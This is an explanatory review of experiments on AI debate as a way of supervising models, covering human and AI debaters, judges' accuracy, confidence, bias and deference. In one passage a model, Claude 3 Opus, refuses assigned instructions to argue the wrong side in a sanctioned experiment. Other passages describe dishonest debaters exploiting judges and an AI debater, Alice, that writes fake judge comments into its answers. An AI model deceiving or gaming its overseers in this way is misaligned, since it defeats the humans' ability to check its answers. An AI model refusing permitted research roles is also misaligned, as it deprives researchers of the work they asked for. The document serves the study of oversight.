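In the next debate, the judge could therefore ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the inputs to a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates makes its output true. The dishonest debater said a circuit with N inputs takes about N² steps. The honest debater said it very probably takes an exponential number, 2 to the power of cN, with c below one half. For 100 inputs, N² is 10,000, while 2 to the power of N/2 is about a million billion.

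The debate ended on a point that takes only school arithmetic to check. Each possible state of a quantum computer has a number called an amplitude. The squares of the amplitudes are probabilities, so they have to add up to 1. At each step, the dishonest debater's supposed algorithm subtracted a small amount from the starting state's amplitude and added the same amount to the solution's. Suppose the two amplitudes are 0.995 and 0.1, whose squares add up to 1. Moving 0.01 across makes them 0.985 and 0.11, whose squares add up to only 0.98. Each side could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest debater used theirs to establish the rule, then pointed out the contradiction.

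The judge and several other people who read the transcript later all identified the honest debater, but they may not have done so by following the mathematics. The judge had said that a lot of it was "over my head", and the dishonest debater had avoided writing out the central step of the algorithm, which might have looked suspicious even to someone who couldn't follow the argument. The honest debater's final formula has a plus sign where the opponent's description requires a minus. Nobody in the debate objected, and the contradiction holds with either sign. Irving and Askell offered the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

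### Answers that rest on expert opinion

The "correct" answer in the quantum debate was the one experts believed. Nobody had proved it, and Irving and Askell describe correctness on this question as partly a matter of human judgement.

Experts can be wrong about such things. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes at least 2 to the power of cn steps, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Computer scientists derived hundreds of results from it. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is slightly slower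 than n.

The refutation does not apply to the quantum debate, because the debaters were discussing circuits and measured time by the number of inputs, ignoring the number of gates. Using the new algorithm on a circuit would require converting the circuit to a 3-SAT formula, which adds variables. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) uses a conversion that gives every gate its own variable, so a circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 two-input gates becomes a formula with 10,100 variables. Even with an exponent slightly below 10,100, the algorithm would take far longer than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the inputs.

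*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stronger hypothesis also remains open. It holds that, for formulas whose clauses can have any length, no algorithm can reduce the exponent from n to a fixed fraction of n. Such formulas are a special kind of circuit, so an algorithm that solved all circuits in subexponential time would refute this hypothesis too.

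But if the debaters had defined their problem as 3-SAT, the answer that every judge accepted would now be false, though the dishonest answer of N² steps would be no better supported than before. A debater who had worked out the new algorithm in 2019 would have counted as the dishonest one. When experimenters take their ground truth from expert opinion, they measure how often judges agree with the experts, which on unsettled questions is not quite the same as how often judges are right.

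### Physics questions

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano continued OpenAI's trials with physics questions that are simple to state but have surprising answers, many of them from Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. The debaters had an advantage because they understood the physics, not because they could see something hidden from the judge. Michael and colleagues describe these as small experiments on tricky questions, meant to show what happens at the limits of optimal play. The tactics that worked therefore matter more than how often the honest side won.

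Barnes and Christiano made the debates recursive to save the judge effort. The debaters narrowed their dispute to one part of an argument at a time, as in the prime-counting example. This works only if the honest debater knows which part to dispute, and dishonest debaters learned to prevent that with obfuscated arguments. Barnes changed the rules but did not solve the problem, and theorists later tried to solve it with prover-estimator debate. The trials did not show how common such arguments would be in practice.

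### Reading comprehension

Later studies used questions with known answers and ran enough debates to measure judges' accuracy. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two such studies in 2022, using questions from QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Debaters argued for competing answers, in one round in the first study and two in the second, so no debater faced more than one refutation. Judges could also read the passage, but only for 90 seconds. According to Michael and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in either study.

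Michael's group at New York University used the same collection in 2023 but changed the experiment considerably. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

The questions concerned science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters on average. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. One debater defended the right answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting. Both could read the whole story. The judge saw only what the debaters quoted, and so started with almost no evidence. In 91 per cent of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 per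 cent chance of being right.

A debate went like this:

1. The judge read the question and gave a probability for each answer.
2. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine.
3. The judge updated the probabilities, asked questions if they wished, and chose whether to stop or continue.
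4. If the judge continued, the debaters replied in turn. The software showed the judge nothing until both had finished, because liars often took longer to write.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who gave both answers 50 per cent and stopped at once would score −1. A judge who was 99 per cent sure would score almost 0 if right and about −6.6 if wrong. Debaters also received scores, and separate leaderboards ranked judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters.

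The group compared debate with consultancy, in which the single adviser could write twice as much per turn. It also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, and people judged in all four conditions.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
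| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When people did the arguing, debate made judges ten percentage points more accurate and took about two thirds as much text. The judges' accuracy also came fairly close to the highest accuracy possible, which Michael and colleagues put at 92.5 per cent because some questions were ambiguous or had a mistaken answer key.

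The size of the advantage is quite uncertain. If we treat every session as independent, the results are compatible with anything from almost no advantage to about 21 points, but the sessions weren't fully independent because the same people and stories recurred. The group also introduced consultancy only in June, four months after the debates began, and the set of debaters changed over that time. The researchers partly checked for these problems, but a new experiment that randomly assigned sessions to the two formats would be more convincing.

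The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Someone who was right 84 per cent of the time and always claimed to be 84 per cent sure would have averaged about −0.63, or roughly −0.75 after the penalty for extra rounds. The actual average of −0.89 was only a little better than refusing to choose. Judges were overconfident when they felt most certain. When they were at least 95 per cent sure after a debate between people, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

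Judges also differed in skill. The best two judged 36 debates between people and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. This mildly supports the idea of superjudges, though some judges would have looked excellent by luck alone.

### How judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read the failures and labelled their causes, often giving one failure several labels. Each format had only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough.

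Dishonest consultants misled the judge 40 per cent of the time. The most common cause of failure in consultancies was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52 per cent of the failures. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage that a dishonest debater leaves out.

Debates failed for other reasons. In 46 per cent of wrong verdicts, the honest debater had used the story's evidence poorly. In 38 per cent, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29 per cent the liar had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. A third of the wrong verdicts came after the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the reasoning that decided the debate. This error is due partly to the judge and partly to the format, because a rule requiring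 one more round would prevent it.

Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only 8 per cent of the failures, or about two debates. This is encouraging for the judge assumption, but most of the judges were experienced debaters who had lied to one another in earlier rounds of the same game. They also learned the right answer after each debate, so they could adjust. People without that practice may be easier to sway with rhetoric.

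Irving and colleagues had wanted any debater caught in a lie to lose automatically. The New York group dropped this rule because honest people misread stories and make mistakes, and asked judges only which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Even without the rule, judges developed a norm of their own and usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes worked against the honest debater, when the dishonest one persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. In at least one debate, the honest debater really had lied, thinking it would help.

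### Why the results differ

The 2022 studies found no benefit and the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues found one, but the 2023 study had changed several things at once. Its debates could always go on for another round, so debaters had to expect a challenge to any false claim. Its judges could not skim the story, and they could ask questions, which the PP and BPP debate had already shown to be important.

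The last difference may explain much of it. A judge with 90 seconds to look at the passage may learn more from it than from two debaters with opposite interests, and can then ignore the debate, while a judge who sees nothing has to rely on the debaters. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so this is only a plausible guess.

The two sets of studies also addressed different questions. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who can already examine the material a little, while the 2023 study tested whether adding a second, opposing expert helps someone who would otherwise depend on one unreliable adviser. A person supervising an AI system could be in either position. If they can open the program or research paper in question but don't have time to understand it, their situation is closer to the 2022 studies. So the null results still count against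 a general claim that debate helps, even though the later design was better in most respects.

### What human debaters cannot stand in for

Irving and Askell worried that people would be reluctant or clumsy liars. The 2023 study partly eases this concern, because its debaters were used to arguing for whichever side they were given, a leaderboard rewarded them for lying well, and as consultants they fooled the judge in two cases out of five. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74 per cent if it argued for the right one.

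Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debates from 78 to 84 per cent and lowered it in consultancies from 80 to 74 per cent. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that debate improves as debaters become more capable, while relying on one adviser becomes more dangerous. But the comparison covers only two levels of skill, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result.

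Fooling someone who hears only one side is also easier than fooling someone while an informed opponent objects. The dishonest debaters may have missed lies that would survive an opponent's objections, or given up too soon. The honest debaters also left evidence unused, so weak debating may have made the 84 per cent figure too high or too low. Two copies of one AI system would at least be evenly matched, unlike most pairs of people.

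The information gap is a more serious limitation. When a debater quotes the decisive sentence of a short story, the judge can see that it is decisive. Human debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story in an average debate, and this was usually enough. An AI system that reasons better than its judge may have a different kind of advantage, because the judge could read every word of a proof or a safety plan and still not see which step fails.

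The physics debates came closer to this situation, and there the dishonest side found a strategy that the rules could not stop. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, possibly because an honest debater can search the story for a passage that refutes a false claim, whereas no such passage exists for a long chain of physical reasoning. Their format also differed from the physics debates in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Their judges started without opinions about the stories, so the study does not test what happens when a judge already favours the wrong answer.

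None of these studies rules out a better dishonest strategy, and experiments of this size could hardly do so. Suppose a trick defeats every honest reply, and a human debater finds it once in 1,000 debates. There is an 86 per cent chance that it would never appear in 154 debates. If it appeared once, it would be just one of two dozen wrong verdicts. An AI system that played 100,000 training debates would find it about 100 times, and each win would make the system more likely to use it again.

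The 2023 study took nearly a year from its first pilots to its final results and produced 250 sessions with human debaters, so recruiting more volunteers is not a practical way to search for rare tricks. Later experiments trained AI debaters instead. One of these, DeepMind's Alice, learned to write fake comments from the judge into its solutions. This tactic does not appear among the causes of error in the New York debates, where the software kept each participant's contributions separate. However, Alice's judge was another model, so other experiments were needed to test AI debaters with human judges.

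## People judging debates between AI systems

By 2024, language models argued well enough to replace human debaters, and researchers began testing people as judges of AI debates. These experiments come closest to what Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, although none trained the debaters against human judges.

### Whether persuasive debaters favour the truth

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the first large experiment of this kind. They used the same collection of reading-comprehension questions as Michael and colleagues, and again only the debaters could read the science-fiction story. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. The 21 judges were right 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78 per cent after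 consultancy and 88 per cent after debate. When they were wrong after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects verdicts. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model, which could not see the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. Neither step used the right answers. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, so verdicts became more accurate. In consultancy, the same selection helped dishonest advisers more, and verdicts became less accurate.

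Khan and colleagues' evidence for the central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, comes mostly from model judges. With human judges, they only compared their best debater with two weaker ones. People were less accurate with both weaker debaters, as expected, but their accuracy was almost the same with each, even though model judges had rated one far above the other. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and models. The debaters in the human experiment had been selected to persuade a model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when debaters learn to persuade people.

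Choosing among drafts is also much weaker than training. The best debater chose from only 16 drafts, so it was unlikely to come across a rare trick, and finding one wouldn't have made later drafts more likely to contain it.

These debaters also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The same problem ended a more ambitious project at New York University. David Rein's *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes two pilots meant to test debate when judges lack understanding rather than information. Five people who could not program had to say which of two outputs a short program would produce, with help from models that could read the code. They were right in eight of ten debates in each pilot, compared with ten of ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second.

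Rein does not count this against debate, and the numbers are too small to show much. A dishonest adviser should often be able to fool someone who can't program, but these advisers were inept. One argued that "Hello world" counted, in an abstract sense, as a sentence beginning with "I". Another insisted that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused any instruction to mislead the judge, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer. It switched less often on harder questions, but the honest side also made more mistakes on those, and the group abandoned the design.

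Irving and Askell worried about this kind of false positive. Later experiments, which also used commercial models as debaters, may have the same problem.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) uses claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. They selected 121 factual claims using six of Irving and Askell's nine criteria for a good task. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

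Judges first said whether a claim was true. Then they questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers or a single copy arguing for an assigned answer. After three rounds, they judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
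| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the advantage was 5 points and not statistically significant. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by 7 points, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helps mainstream judges most. The difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate. When a dishonest adviser contradicted judges who had been right, 60 per cent of mainstream judges gave up the right answer, compared with 39 per cent of sceptics.

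The experiment is a fairly weak test of biased judges. Before the sessions, sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than the other judges, so their view of the pandemic apparently had little effect on how they judged these claims.

Carro and colleagues tied the questions more closely to people's beliefs in their October 2026 study. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. A session on supersonic aircraft could go like this:

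1. The participant chooses between two general statements. One says that people have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the other says that nobody has managed to do this reliably.
2. The participant chooses between two specific statements and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The true one says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one says that it funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable.
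3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for the specific statements, in three turns each of at most 100 words.
4. The participant chooses between the specific statements again and gives a new confidence.

People who hold the false general belief tend to choose the false specific statement because it fits that belief. Each participant judged only one debate, had no special knowledge of the topic and was told not to look anything up.

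### How much debate helped

Carro and colleagues lead with the result in the first row of this table. The "after" figures in the second and third rows were recorded after the debate but before any discussion.

| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
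| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| *These three groups combined* | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The study counts 507 participants, but its separate groups add up to 493.

In the first group, the number of correct verdicts rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. Carro and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement (p = .028, after correcting for the number of tests), but their test compares the judges' final verdicts with their earlier ones, not with chance. The result of 92 coin tosses would be at least this far from 50 per cent about 17.5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' final accuracy runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, so this group's results alone do not show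 that people judge such debates better than chance.

Part of the improvement could also come from guessing again. Fewer than half the group were right at the start, so if everyone had ignored the debate and picked again at random, about 46 would have been right. That would account for eight of the 15 additional correct verdicts.

However, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first changed their minds (35 per cent), compared with only four of the 38 who were right (11 per cent). If people had switched at random, regardless of what they read, a gap this large would be unlikely (p ≈ .008). So the debates did push people towards the right answer.

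The next two groups in the table did the same thing up to this point, but improved by 11 and 4 points instead of 16. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, which is clearly better than chance (p ≈ .002, if we treat every verdict as independent). The best estimate of the benefit is therefore about ten points, but these judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their result is compatible with a full carry-over or with none. People who answered a different question after the debate were right about as often as those who answered the same one. However, the accuracy of those who answered a different question was not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two groups could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

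### Debate against a single adviser

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy and consultancy does not, but they report no direct statistical comparison of the two with human judges. That comparison is needed because one change can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the difference between the two changes could easily be due to chance.

After debate, 53 of 92 people were right, and after consultancy, 39 of 80 were. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. Debate does better when the groups are compared on how much they improved (p ≈ .03), but partly because the debate group started low. With all three debate groups combined, p is about .1 on either comparison. The studies by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues found significant advantages for debate. This study's results also favour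 debate, but they would not establish the advantage by themselves.

All these comparisons use an adviser that defends the wrong answer about half the time. An adviser that says what it believes would be much harder to beat on questions this easy for AI models. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, picked the true statement about 85 per cent of the time without reading any debate, so a person who asked it would have done far better than the people who judged debates. Debate is still useful because its purpose is to supervise models whose answers people can't yet trust.

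### Judges who start from a false belief

The average combines very different results for people with true and false general beliefs. In the three debate groups combined, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 64.6 to 70.2 per cent among the 181 people who started with the true general belief, and from 28.0 to 44.1 per cent among the 143 who started with the false one.

Debate helped the second group more, partly because it had more room to improve, but the dishonest debater still won 56 per cent of the debates they judged. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judge believed or let them choose a side. A debater that knew the judge's belief and could choose its side would have won more often by agreeing with the judge, even when the judge was wrong. Training that rewarded wins in front of such judges would therefore reward debaters for defending the judges' false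 beliefs.

The same data give a rough estimate of c, the quantity in the earlier formula for how often an honest debater can correct a judge. Of the 167 people who were wrong before the debate, 58 (35 per cent) were right after it. Dishonest debaters persuaded 25 (16 per cent) of the 157 people who had been right to abandon the true answer. The 35 per cent figure probably overstates c for systematic errors. People's average confidence in their first answers was only about 60 out of 100, so many of the errors were guesses, which should be easier to correct than settled beliefs.

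### Confidence, votes and discussion

A developer could make human verdicts more reliable by using only the confident ones. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75 per cent confidence, they kept about two thirds of the questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. Filtering by confidence worked less well for Carro and colleagues. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent, but left 28 per cent of the verdicts.

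Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who questioned a single adviser became much more confident, from 57 to 73 on average, while their accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, so stated confidence was only slightly informative after debate and misleading after consultancy. If a developer gave confident verdicts more weight in training, the training would also reward debaters for making judges confident, whether or not the judges were right.

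Voting produced the highest accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues. After 216 people had judged debates individually, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. The difference after the debate is only two groups, so the study doesn't show that weighting helps.

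Taking the majority vote of three judges should add little accuracy when each is right only 58.6 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, Condorcet's formula predicts that the majority will be right 62.8 per cent of the time. The majority was right in 30 of 36 groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but in only 15 of 36 where most had started with the false one, so voting did not remove the error they shared.

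Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After three to ten minutes of online chat in small groups, people's accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The accuracy of people who deliberated with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance.

Pooling verdicts helped much more in Khan and colleagues' study. Combining up to six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. Their judges were usually right to begin with, and the genuine quotations gave them reliable evidence to agree on.

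### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight AI models. This table shows the results when they let the models answer for themselves:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
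| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The study's title says that humans correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. That describes the change in accuracy, but most of these models were still more accurate than people after the debate. The larger ones already knew most of the answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy but could still lower it.

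The small models lost accuracy largely because they tended to favour whichever debater spoke first. Llama was right 83 per cent of the time when the honest debater's argument came first and 42 per cent when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68 and 27 per cent.

Carro and colleagues instructed the models to answer from an assigned general belief, to make them resemble people with false beliefs. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief may have been following one instruction over the other, rather than holding on to a conviction as a person would.

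Panels of models did no better overall. Voting did not significantly help, and neither did increasing a panel from three judges to seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. But discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas. Carro and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so they can't say which made the difference.

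Rahman and colleagues had more success with imitation judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it judged about 78 per cent of debates correctly, compared with 70 per cent for people. But it agreed with the human verdict in only 66 per cent of debates, and two judges with those accuracies would agree in about 61 per cent even if their errors were unrelated. These models may therefore be useful judges, but they are poor evidence of how particular people would decide.

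### Assigned sides, untrained debaters and small gaps in ability

In all four projects, the researchers decided which debater would lie. They could therefore count how often the truth won, but not test whether debaters trying to win would choose to tell the truth, as the safety guarantee requires.

Carro and colleagues restricted the dishonest debater further. They feared that two models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position, so they required each debater to argue from the general belief behind its statement. In the debate about supersonic flight, the dishonest debater therefore had to claim that supersonic airliners did not functionally exist, after its opponent had named Concorde. Without this restriction, it could have replied that, by the honest debater's own dates, the ban came in 1973 and Concorde's commercial service began in 1976, so it is doubtful that there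 was an "existing market" to constrain. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in these fields checked them.

The judges' access to evidence also varied. Khan's judges saw quotations they knew to be genuine, and were right 88 per cent of the time. Rahman's debaters cited sources, and their judges were right 70 per cent of the time. Carro's judges had only the debaters' word for most facts, and were right 59 per cent of the time. The questions and the people differed too, so evidence may explain only part of the difference in accuracy. But Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was less accurate when debaters could not use quotations, because lying became easier. For the same reason, Irving and Askell had required that the judge be able to check some facts.

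None of these experiments tests a large gap in reasoning ability between debaters and judges. Khan and colleagues instead gave the debaters a text that the judges could not see. The debaters in the other two large studies probably knew more than their judges about COVID-19 or exoplanets, but a layperson can follow an argument about whether an exoplanet has been found. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because they involve unfamiliar facts rather than long reasoning. Rein's pilots came closest to testing a gap in understanding, but the models could not lie well enough to exploit it.

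The debaters also had no chance to learn their judges' habits. Khan and colleagues selected theirs using a model's preferences, and the others followed written instructions. In the 20-step example, learning the judge's systematic errors raised a dishonest debater's chance of winning from 5 to 64 per cent. These experiments measure something like the 5 per cent figure, and measuring the 64 per cent figure would take many more human verdicts. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts in over 1,000 hours of judging. At that pace, a training run with 100,000 human verdicts would take more than 15,000 hours.

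## Experiments on bias in human judges

The experiments with human judges so far mostly measured how often the judges were right. Other experiments test whether influences unrelated to the truth can affect their verdicts.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues named belief bias as one influence on human judges. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already accept its conclusion instead of whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, someone might argue that everything that flies has lungs and aeroplanes have no lungs, so aeroplanes don't fly. The reasoning is valid, although the first premise is false. A person with belief bias tends to call the reasoning faulty because aeroplanes obviously fly. The same person may accept the argument that maples are trees because all trees have roots and maples have roots. That reasoning is invalid, since carrots also have roots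 but aren't trees.

If Alice opens a debate with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob has to argue against it from other premises. Alice and Bob may both accept those premises and so not defend them, even though the judge rejects them.

Irving and colleagues suggested remedies including voting, choosing and training judges, and excluding questions that people judge badly. Developers could also change the judges' instructions, because people do better on science tests when told to answer based on what is known rather than what they believe. Skilled debaters would probably try to influence the judges' bias themselves, which helps if the bias is easier to weaken than to strengthen.

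In the experiments by Rahman et al. and Carro et al., debate made people with mistaken beliefs about the subject more accurate on average. But a judge can also have beliefs about the debaters, for instance that AI systems are usually right.

### Judges who trust the AI system

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. The researchers were concerned that this knowledge would lead to confirmation bias in favour of the model's answers.

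In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 without using the internet, and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate without rebuttals. When the researchers asked the model directly, it got exactly three of each participant's four questions right.

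| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| Participants, first guess | 55% |
| Participants, after questioning the model | 69% |
| Participants, after reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The difference between 69 and 73 per cent could easily be due to chance. But on the questions that the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it should be repeated. A plausible explanation is that the arguments made people defer less to the model. Based on the average changes in people's stated probabilities, someone who started undecided would have ended up 74 per cent sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, and 83 per cent sure without them.

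Participants correctly answered 72 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't need to catch a mistake. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceived people competently.

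The participants also took a test of belief bias, which included the arguments about aeroplanes and maples. Their scores correlated only weakly with their accuracy on the main questions (r = 0.15). This counts against using such tests to select judges, but accuracy on four questions is a very rough measure of ability.

### The comparison with simple deference

A participant who just copied the model's answers would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than the people who questioned it. Most earlier debate experiments could not reveal this problem because their consultants were wrong half the time, so copying them would have given only 50 per cent accuracy.

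It is hard to improve on a system that is usually right. Let a be the share of questions the system gets right, r the probability that a judge accepts a right answer, and w the probability that the judge rejects a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is ar + (1 − a)w, which is better than deference only if

(1 − a)w > a(1 − r).

In the first experiment, the system was right 75 per cent of the time, and the results imply that the judges accepted about 82 per cent of its right answers and rejected about 38 per cent of its wrong ones. Compared with accepting every answer, they gained about 9 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting wrong answers and lost about 13 by rejecting right ones. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, even a judge who rejected every wrong answer would lose accuracy overall by rejecting more than about one right answer in 19.

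This comparison makes sense for a user who wants the right answer, but it can mislead when the verdicts are used to train the system. A judge who always defers approves every answer, so training on those verdicts cannot teach the system which answers were wrong. The participants approved about 82 per cent of right answers and 62 per cent of wrong ones. Their verdicts would therefore have favoured right answers on average, even though they were less accurate than deference.

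Recchia and colleagues also used this comparison to re-examine an encouraging result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything its judges know. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model fewer messages than those who ended up wrong, 4.5 on average against 5.6. This pattern is suggestive, but people may also have had longer conversations because some questions were harder.

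### More time to check

The second experiment gave people a better chance to find the model's mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked on 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The answers were again right three times in four. Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

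People with the suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time and people without them 74 per cent, so again neither group did better than it would have by deferring. The suggestions were not very good. Experts thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong would help a layperson find the right answer.

Ten other people did the research without AI help and were also right 73 per cent of the time. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. This difference in spread fits the idea that most people followed GPT-4, since anyone who always copied it would have scored 75 per cent. But ten people are too few to show whether its answers held good researchers back.

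After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who received a $15 bonus for each right answer. One of them wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as they learn more. The increase is therefore a sign that something went wrong, and confirmation bias is a likely cause. Another possible cause is misleading information online about the questions GPT-4 got wrong, of which there were only 12. Many participants also treated the absence of contrary evidence as support for the answer. That is reasonable for someone who would recognise contrary evidence, but a layperson reading about surgery may not recognise it.

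The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), notes that it did not test debates with several turns. Trust in the AI system could still affect such debates, because a judge may know or guess which answer the system would give outside the debate and favour that side. For example, a judge might believe what a system says about its own safety because it has been right about so much else.

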